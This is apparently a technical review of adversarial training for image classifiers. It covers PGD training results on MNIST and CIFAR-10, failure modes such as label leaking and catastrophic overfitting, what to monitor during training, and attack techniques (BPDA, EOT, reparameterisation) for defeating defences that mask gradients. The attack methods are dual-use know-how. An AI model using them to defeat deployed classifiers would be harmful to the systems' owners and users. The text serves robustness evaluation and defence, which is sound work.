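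Feng and Paudice proved convergence only for gradient descent. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied training that alternates between finding the best attack on the current classifier and finding the best classifier against that attack. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier. For training in batches, *AT-Field* (2026) offers a proof that updates from different batches can work against each other and cycle.

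The argument that the outer step works on deep networks is therefore mainly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Many peaks of similar height

The inner step might also have failed, because the loss of a deep network has many peaks within the budget. Earlier researchers had concluded that finding a high one was intractable and settled for a linear approximation. To test this concern, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each dataset and ran PGD with 100,000 restarts per image, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The results led them to conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better than PGD.

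The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. The peaks were distinct. Any two were about as far apart as two random points within the budget, and their directions from the original image were almost at right angles. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Adversarially trained networks had much lower peaks than ordinary ones, and these peaks were again close to each other in height.

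If all the peaks that gradient methods can reach are about equally high, it matters little which one PGD finds, and a network trained against PGD should also resist other gradient-based attacks. Mądry and colleagues compared this with cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power but not necessarily against those with unlimited power. They acknowledged that there could be a much higher, isolated peak that gradient methods rarely find.

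Later work supports the conjecture for these networks, but only if PGD is well tuned. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found the common settings (signed gradients, cross-entropy loss and a constant step) suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over a year. They also showed that PGD can miss an adversarial example even on a linear classifier. With three or more classes, the usual loss pushes the image towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, but the allowed perturbation may be too small to reach that class and still large enough to reach another. In a million trials on random three-class linear models, PGD with two starts fooled the classifier in 96.16% of the cases where an attack was possible. Running PGD once against each wrong class, which they named MultiTargeted, succeeded in all of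 them.

### Why the network has to be larger

Adversarial training can require a much more complicated decision boundary than ordinary training, because it has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around the data points, not just the points themselves. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST by starting with a tiny network, whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but under PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. As the networks grew, the worst-case loss fell.

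On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times wider. The table gives accuracy on the full test set of 10,000 images, at ε = 8.

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
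| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Only PGD training gave real robustness, since the networks trained on one-step examples misclassified every image under PGD. Widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but its robust accuracy by only 2.1. This suggests that a larger network mostly recovers clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Even so, the wide network's clean accuracy was about 8 points lower than with ordinary training.

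### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network labelled 98.8% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 93.2% against one 40-step run of PGD and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts, the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. The accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single step of FGSM.

The wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% when PGD ran for 20 steps. The 4.2-point difference between the two attacks is a reason never to report robustness against the training attack alone. When Mądry and colleagues used 30 steps of PGD to maximise Carlini and Wagner's loss instead, accuracy was 46.8%. They called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory". RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, lists several later adversarially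 trained models with robust accuracy of 66% to 67%.

Part of the gap between the datasets comes from the images. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the MNIST network, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these had a single non-zero weight, so it compared one pixel with a threshold. MNIST pixels are mostly near 0 or near 1. A budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel only to 0.3 and lower an inked one only to 0.7, so a threshold in between removes most of the perturbation. Pixel values in colour photographs are not separated in this way. Thresholds alone were not enough, though. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

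### The public challenges

Mądry and colleagues also invited anyone to break their networks. For the *MNIST challenge* (2017) and the *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), they published the training code and the architecture but kept the weights secret for a few months. Participants submitted a perturbed copy of the whole test set. The organisers released the weights in October 2017 for MNIST and in December for CIFAR-10, and opened a second ranking for white-box attacks.

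| Attack | MNIST accuracy (ε = 0.3) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Best black-box attack | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| White-box PGD, one run | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
| White-box PGD with restarts | 89.62% (50 restarts) | 45.21% (10 restarts) |
| Best white-box attack by August 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| Later white-box attack | 88.00% (2021) | 44.00% (2020) |

Nobody broke either network. The organisers of the MNIST challenge stopped accepting entries in May 2022, by which time about four and a half years of attacks had lowered the network's accuracy only 1.6 points below the result of PGD with restarts. Many of those gains came from better searching. Gowal and colleagues brought the MNIST network down to 88.21% by tuning ordinary PGD, a lower accuracy than the more elaborate attacks then on the leaderboard had reached. Their MultiTargeted attack brought the CIFAR-10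 network down to 44.03%. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) reports 44.00% with about a fiftieth of the computation, using starting points chosen to make the network's outputs vary more.

The challenge networks held up far better than defensive distillation and the ten detectors, most of which new attacks had left with little or no effect. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) described PGD training as the most successful defence at the time, citing evidence that included the 2018 retest by Athalye and colleagues. However, the challenges tested only two networks, and every entrant had to keep changes to the images within the limit used in training.

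### Why stronger attacks gained so little

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training set, so the network lowers its loss by classifying them correctly. This leaves fewer mistakes for an attacker to find, even one who searches the same region with a better method. Defensive distillation removed the gradient that led to adversarial examples but left the examples in place.

During training, the network could lower its measured loss without becoming robust, by learning to mask its gradients so that PGD fails. This is harder against a many-step attack from a random start than against a one-step attack, but still possible, so one has to check the trained network for gradient masking.

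Several checks suggest that the networks trained by Mądry and colleagues do not mask their gradients. When gradients are masked, attacks prepared on a substitute network often work better than attacks that use the defended network's own gradients, but against these networks they worked worse. With 100 steps and 20 restarts, PGD left the MNIST network 89.3% accurate when it used the network's own gradients, and 95.7% accurate when it used those of an independently trained copy. For CIFAR-10, the figures with seven steps were 50.0% and 64.2%.

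The tutorial's small MNIST network, adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1, had an error rate of 2.8% under PGD, compared with 71% for an ordinarily trained copy. Doubling the number of steps, changing their size and adding a random start altered the 2.8% error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The tutorial then plots the loss around a test image along the gradient and along a random direction. The loss climbs steeply for the ordinary network but is almost flat in both directions for the adversarially trained one. It could still climb steeply in some other direction, since the image has 784 dimensions, but the plot and the failed attacks together suggest that the loss near the image really is low.

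### What the method does not guarantee

The training objective guarantees robustness only where the true worst-case loss is low, and on CIFAR-10 it often is not. The challenge network misclassified 56% of attacked test images. The objective also averages over training images, so even a perfect solution would guarantee nothing about a new image. It does not cover larger perturbations or other norms either. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply when the perturbation budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

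An image that survived every attack may still have an adversarial example that the attacks missed. The tutorial checks for this in its small MNIST network by calculating, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take under any allowed perturbation. If the true class scores highest throughout the final range, the image is provably safe. At a budget of 0.1, this method could not verify a single test image, and it gave a useful result only when the budget was about a thousand times smaller. The ranges widen with each layer and soon include values that no real perturbation could produce, so a failed proof does not mean that an adversarial example exists. For a network trained to keep these ranges narrow, the method guaranteed that no attack within a budget of 0.1 could raise the test error above 9.67%. That network's clean error was 5.15%, compared with 0.85% for the network trained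 with PGD.

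## Ways adversarial training goes wrong and how to notice

Adversarial training can appear to work and still produce a network that a slightly different attack defeats, because the training loop measures the loss only on examples that its own attack produces.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet batches in which half the images were adversarial. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the network classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of attacked images correctly. This suggests a problem, because an attack should not make images easier to classify.

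They called this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label by a simple and predictable rule, and they argued that the network had learned to recognise the perturbation and use it to predict the label. The effect vanished when they switched to a one-step attack that does not use the true label and moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones.

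The CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had the same symptom. They classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images but misclassified every PGD example.

Withholding the true label from the attack used in training can prevent label leaking, but the network remains weak against attacks that take several small steps. The ImageNet network trained on the least-likely-class attack was 74.5% accurate against one step of that attack at a budget of 8, but a similar run was only 3.0% accurate against ten small steps, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels, which casts doubt on the idea that using them causes it. The paper also reports that the gradients at the clean and attacked images had become slightly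 negatively correlated, so a step that should have raised the loss could lower it.

### Gradients that point the wrong way

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied the same ImageNet network and explained why one-step training goes wrong. A network can reach a low loss on one-step examples by becoming robust, or by developing a loss surface that bends so sharply beside each image that the gradient there no longer leads to high losses. The training objective does not distinguish between these outcomes.

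Suppose that brightening one pixel by the full budget raises the loss from 0.1 to 3, while darkening it by the same amount leaves the loss at 0.1. If the loss dips very slightly at the start of the brightening, the gradient at the original image points towards darkening. FGSM then darkens the pixel by the full budget, gets a loss of 0.1, and misses the adversarial example that brightening would have produced.

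On an ordinary Inception v3, a one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the network trained with one-step attacks, it reached 7%. Defensive distillation had made gradients vanish, but this network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 on average, against 0.10), though less useful to a one-step attack.

The simplest way to get around this is to use half the perturbation budget on a random step, then compute the gradient. The table gives accuracy at a budget of about 16. The twenty-step figures come from Kurakin and colleagues, and the rest from Tramèr and colleagues.

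| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| One step, prepared on another network | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Two steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| Random move, then one step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| Twenty steps | 0.7% | 1.5% |

On the trained network, a random step followed by one gradient step caused more errors than two gradient steps. The gradient at the original image was therefore a less useful first direction than a random one. The transfer attack also caused more errors than the direct one-step attack, which is another sign of gradient masking.

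Adding the random move to the training attack did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained this way was over 90% accurate against the modified attack but 18.0% accurate against 20 steps of PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training instead. In each batch, the adversarial examples come either from the current network or from one of several other networks with fixed weights. Training cannot weaken the examples from the fixed networks. For a larger ImageNet network, this method raised accuracy under the worst of the transfer attacks from 65.5% to 73.0%, and a network trained this way came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition. But the method protects only against transfer attacks. Multi-step attacks with access to the weights fooled these networks about as often as before.

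### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training returned in 2020 because PGD training is slow. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, needed almost 83 hours to run the original CIFAR-10 recipe on their hardware. They replaced PGD with one FGSM step from a random starting point, and added a faster training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. This reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Most of the saving came from the schedule and arithmetic, since PGD training with the same two changes reached that accuracy in about 17 minutes.

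Small changes to the training recipe made it fail. These are the CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of up to 8/255, against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
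| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The runs that ended at zero had been robust earlier in training. Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one case around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within a single epoch. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone tracking only that figure would have seen a sudden improvement.

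They traced the collapse to a quantity called gradient alignment. It is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, averaged over images:

alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓ L(x, y), ∇ₓ L(x + η, y) )

The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, and FGSM then finds the worst perturbation exactly. If the two gradients are at right angles, the alignment is 0 and one step is close to useless. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The collapse also happened in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, where one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

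Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD and then pushing every pixel value to the edge of the budget, which removes that variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. They argue instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter, because some values do not end at the edge. A random start with a step of 10/255 typically gives a perturbation as long as that of plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM with that smaller step did about as well as the random-start version (45.4% and 45.6%, both with early stopping).

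A random start therefore only postpones the failure. In one set of experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Longer training can also bring the failure back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

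L(x + δ, y) + λ · (1 − alignment)

Here δ is the one-step perturbation, and *SORA* (2026) gives 0.2 as the recommended λ for CIFAR-10. GradAlign prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of 200 epochs, but it makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating a gradient. That uses up much of the time saved by avoiding PGD.

Remedies that need less compute change the training attack. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switches to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins, and the network then recovers. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes N-FGSM, which uses a stronger perturbation without projecting it back into the budget, and FGSM-MEP, which chooses each starting point using perturbations from earlier epochs.

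Research on the cause continues. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to respond to regardless of what else is in the image. On this account, the network reacts to the FGSM perturbation instead of the object. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) compares the weights with their moving average every 100 batches and attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that does not affect the training loss. It finds no consistent warning in the training logs at the scale of epochs.

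A direct test takes little compute, however. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. This check is worth doing in every fast run, but stopping early is a poor substitute for a better training attack. In their table, the run that stopped early without a random start lost 14 points of clean accuracy.

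### Robust overfitting

PGD training can also overfit gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. The schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

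They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In ordinary training, deep networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, so people tend to train for as long as they can. In adversarial training, doing this can reduce robustness by more than a better method would increase it. TRADES, a later method that balances clean and robust accuracy, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, apparently a large improvement on PGD training. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training, with the same architecture and test attack, by keeping the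 best weights from the run. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

Choosing weights by their test score is a form of cheating, because the test images then influence the result. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images and kept the weights with the highest robust accuracy on those. On a smaller network, these weights reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the weights with the best test score.

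No other single remedy beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalties on large weights gave at most 47.0%. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 50.9%. Gradually lowering the learning rate smoothed the curve but also lowered its peak. Larger networks were more robust, but their robustness still declined as training continued. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping clearly beat early stopping alone.

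The cause is less clear than the remedy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists two main suspected causes from earlier experiments: memorisation of training images that the network cannot classify robustly, and a loss that changes sharply when the weights change. It describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) examines the features that classes share as a possible cause, and shows that the decline is much milder at a budget of 2/255 than at 8/255. Overfitting need not be harmful. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Zhang, Ding and colleagues proved that a simplified network can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and stay robust on new data, if the signal is strong enough and the budget is moderate.

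Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting need separate remedies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that networks trained with GradAlign avoided the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting but still lost a little robustness on test images in longer runs. Training images distinguish the two problems, because PGD accuracy collapses on both training and test images in catastrophic overfitting, but in robust overfitting it keeps rising on the training images while falling on the test images.

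### An attack too weak for the network

Label leaking, misdirected gradients and catastrophic overfitting all happen when the training attack falls well short of the true worst case for the current weights at the chosen budget. The network can then lower its training loss by making the attack fail, without becoming more robust. To prevent this, the attack must stay close to the worst case until training ends.

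Wong and colleagues' conclusion that defenders do not need strong attacks during training holds only for some settings. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found little difference between one-step and ten-step training at budgets up to 6/255, where the loss is nearly linear within the budget. At larger budgets, even training with two-step PGD could collapse. Defenders therefore need to recheck a training attack that worked at one budget, or for 30 epochs, when they increase the budget or train for longer.

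A defender can check for this by attacking the same weights with more steps and restarts. Accuracy normally drops somewhat under a stronger attack. For example, the wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores ten points lower against 20-step PGD than against FGSM. A drop like 86.7% to 0.0% means the training attack has stopped working, and the defender should go back to earlier weights and train with more attack steps, GradAlign or a smaller perturbation budget.

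### What to monitor during training

- **Clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack.** Attacked images should not score higher than clean ones, and a sudden jump in attacked accuracy is a warning.
- **Multi-step PGD accuracy on one training batch**, at least once per epoch. A fall towards zero means catastrophic overfitting.
- **PGD accuracy on about 1,000 held-out images**, once per epoch. Save the weights whenever it reaches a new high, and use the best set at the end.
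- **Gradient alignment**, if training uses only one or two steps. A sharp drop means that the training attack is no longer reliable.
- **Accuracy under a transfer attack**, on the saved weights. It should be higher than accuracy under a direct attack.

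## How to recognise misleading gradients and attack anyway

Networks trained on one-step attacks can learn to give attackers misleading gradients. Other defences do this from the start, because their design includes a step that breaks the gradient. Athalye and colleagues named these cases "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. The term is narrower than "gradient masking", because it covers only defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. A designer may cause this by accident, for example by adding a filter to clean up images.

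The distinction helps an attacker because a flaw in the design is visible in the description of the defence. Anyone who reads that a defence rounds pixel values, draws random numbers or runs a long loop knows where the gradient breaks. Athalye and colleagues described three types:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation without a usable derivative, or because of numerical errors.
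- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defence draws random numbers at test time.
- **Vanishing and exploding gradients** shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously because the input passes through a very long chain of computations.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the right class, can mask gradients in a way that fits none of these three types.

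### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Rounding is the simplest way to shatter a gradient. A defender might round every pixel value to a coarser scale, hoping to erase small perturbations. As a pixel value rises, the rounded value stays constant, jumps, and stays constant again. Its derivative is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. JPEG compression also rounds numbers, so it has the same effect.

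Numerical errors can shatter gradients even in an undefended network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in classifiers trained on voting data. These classifiers often gave one class a probability of 1 and the other 0. The paper traced the problem to the limits of floating-point arithmetic and solved it by changing the attack's loss. Carlini and Wagner had solved it similarly for defensive distillation, by working with the logits.

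When the defence itself contains the broken step, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This runs the real defence on the forward pass, which computes the output, and replaces the broken step with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Suppose a defence processes the image with a function g and passes the result to a classifier f. If g changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the natural stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The gradient at a point x̂ is then

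∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker processes the image x̂ with the defence g, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and applies that gradient to x̂ as if g were not there.

For example, suppose a defence rounds a pixel value x to one decimal place, giving g(x), and the classifier computes the score 10(g(x) − 0.65). A negative score means one class and a positive score the other. An input of 0.62 rounds to 0.6 and scores −0.5. The true gradient is zero, because 0.61 and 0.63 also round to 0.6, so PGD leaves x unchanged. If the attacker replaces g with the identity when computing the gradient, the gradient is 10, so the attacker increases x. The score does not change at first, but the gradient stays at 10 and the attacker keeps increasing x. At 0.67 the input rounds to 0.7, the score becomes +0.5 and the class changes.

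The method also works for a broken layer inside the network, and the stand-in can be any smooth function that resembles the layer. For a unit that outputs 1 for values above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, it can be a steep S-shaped curve such as 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5))), since the unit does not resemble the identity. At x = 0.45 the unit's derivative is zero, while the curve's is about 2.35.

BPDA gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. BPDA is easy to program. The attack library *advertorch v0.1* (2019) provides a wrapper that keeps a defence's forward pass and takes a replacement for the backward pass as an argument. Athalye and colleagues add that BPDA can help even when a layer has a derivative, if another function's derivative works better for the attack.

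### Why the real defence must stay on the forward pass

Attacking the bare classifier and submitting the result to the defended one can fail. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that the attacker needs the real transformation to compute the true loss.

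The rounding example shows this if the score becomes 10(g(x) − 0.72) and the attack starts from x = 0.70. An attacker who leaves out the rounding computes a score of +0.1 at x = 0.73 and stops, thinking the attack has worked. The real defence rounds 0.73 to 0.7 and gives a score of −0.2. An attacker who keeps the rounding on the forward pass gets −0.2 and continues to 0.76, which rounds to 0.8 and scores +0.8.

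A deep network adds another problem, because its gradient depends on the input. The defence changes x̂ to g(x̂) before the classifier receives it, so the attacker needs the gradient at g(x̂). An attacker who leaves the defence out of the calculation gets the gradient at x̂ instead.

An attack that leaves out the defence is a transfer attack from a substitute model. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) measured how much this weakens the attack on a classifier with JPEG compression and an output layer that also obstructs gradients. The original evaluation attacked the undefended network and transferred the results, which left 74% accuracy. A self-tuning version of PGD, transferred the same way, left 51%. When Pintor and colleagues used BPDA for both obstacles and ran PGD on the complete defence, accuracy fell to about 1%.

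### When the stand-in is poor

BPDA can fail if the stand-in is a bad match. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random sequence of image transformations before classification. Its inventors trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used these networks as the stand-ins for BPDA. The defence held up well, and Mucsányi and colleagues still ranked it among the best in 2023.

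In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and repeated the attack with different gradients. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD. Clean accuracy was about 88%. The table gives accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

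| Gradient used for the transformations | Differentiable transformations only | Nearly all BaRT transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained stand-ins | 65.3% | 52.3% |
| Identity | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| Exact | 26.1% | not available |
| Exact where possible, trained stand-ins elsewhere | not applicable | 25.2% |

Attacks that used the trained stand-ins did worse than attacks that treated the transformations as if they did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a stand-in could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but cropping a 224-by-224 image moves pixels much further. The stand-ins were trained on untransformed images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. With several transformations in a row, one bad approximation can also spoil the whole gradient.

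A failed BPDA attack is weak evidence that a defence works. The attacker should use exact gradients wherever they exist, and compare any trained approximation with the identity function.

### Random defences and EOT

A randomised defence might resize each image by a random amount or switch off random units in the network. The gradient is then correct for one draw of the random numbers, but the defence makes a new draw when it classifies the finished image, so a perturbation computed for the first draw may fail to fool the network.

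Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average instead. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from k random draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 or −1 with equal chance. The average is +1, so the attack should raise the pixel value. PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the gradient's sign, so with one draw per step it moves the pixel up and down equally often and makes no progress on average. If it averages ten draws per step, the mean is negative only when two or fewer of them are +3, which has a probability of (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or about 5%. With thirty draws, the probability of a negative mean is about 0.3%.

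The method came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) averaged over random camera positions, lighting and printing errors to make an object that would fool a classifier from many viewpoints. They 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. They drew new transformations at every step. This also matters when attacking defences, because a perturbation optimised on the same few draws throughout may work only for those.

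When a defence is both random and non-differentiable, an attacker can combine EOT with BPDA by averaging BPDA gradients. EOT can also help against a non-random defence with a very jagged loss surface. Pintor and colleagues attacked one such network, k-Winners-Take-All, by averaging over 2,000 copies of the image with random noise added. Together with more steps and a corrected PGD program, this lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%.

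Carlini and colleagues recommend first running the attack with the defence's randomness fixed at a single draw. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it, probably a mistake in the attack. Once it succeeds, the attacker can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate starts to fall.

### When averaging is not enough

EOT gives the right direction on average, but individual estimates can be very noisy. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a defence made of differentiable random transformations to be as robust as possible. Standard EOT lowered its accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 70.8%, while their improved attack lowered it to 6.3%. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.8% under standard EOT and 29.9% under the improved attack.

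They made three changes. They averaged the logits over the draws before computing the loss, whereas standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. Their loss was the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. They also reduced the influence of some layers on the gradient, and used momentum, which carries part of each step into later ones. The changes worked best together. Accuracy was still 51% without momentum, and 23% with the improved momentum method alone.

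Their explanation is that all three reduce the effect of noise. For a smooth, convex problem, the error of gradient descent after T steps is of the order

1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures the noise in the gradient. Doubling the noise therefore requires about four times as many steps once the second term dominates. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so this is only a guide, but in their tests the attacks with less noisy gradients were indeed stronger. An attacker can measure the noise by checking how often the sign of a single draw's gradient agrees with the sign of the average. In the example with +3 and −1, it agrees half the time.

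Even the improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, so ten draws and a few dozen steps may be far too few for a randomised defence.

### Long loops and reparameterisation

Some defences run a loop that gradually changes the input into something more like a normal image, then classify the result. An attacker who differentiates through the loop multiplies the gradient by one factor per iteration. If each factor is 0.8, fifty iterations shrink the gradient to about 0.000014 times its original size. If each factor is 1.2, the gradient grows to about 9,100 times its original size.

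Reparameterisation avoids differentiating the loop by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h that produces such images from a new variable z:

x = h(z), where g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The defended classifier's output is then f(h(z)), and the attacker can compute its gradient with respect to z without involving g.

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the loop moves any input towards the nearest point where a = b. The attacker sets h(z) = (z, z). If the classifier's score is 10(a + b − 0.9), the image (0.4, 0.4) scores −1. The gradient with respect to z is 20, so the attacker raises z to 0.46, which brings the score to +0.2. The loop does not undo the change because the pixels are still equal.

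For real images, h can be a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The attacker looks for a z whose picture is close to the original image but fools the classifier, by minimising

‖h(z) − x‖² + c · L(h(z))

where L is low when the classifier is wrong. Each step differentiates the generator only once.

Reparameterisation fails if the real loop changes h(z). Against Defense-GAN, a 2018 defence, it always worked on an idealised version of the loop. But the real loop shifted the adversarial images slightly, and they no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead.

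### Five warning signs

To use the attacks above, someone must first notice a problem with the gradient. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest such a problem. In each, either an attacker with more freedom or information does no better than one with less, or an attack misses adversarial examples that must exist.

1. **One-step attacks beat iterative attacks.** An iterative attack could take the same single step and then try to improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local peak of the loss.
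2. **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run a black-box attack, so knowing the weights should not be a disadvantage.
3. **Unbounded attacks do not always succeed.** With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Any failure is a failure of the search.
4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Random changes mostly cancel each other out, so a working gradient should find an adversarial example far more easily than 100,000 random guesses.
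5. **A larger budget does not increase success.** Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so an attacker with the larger budget can do at least as well.

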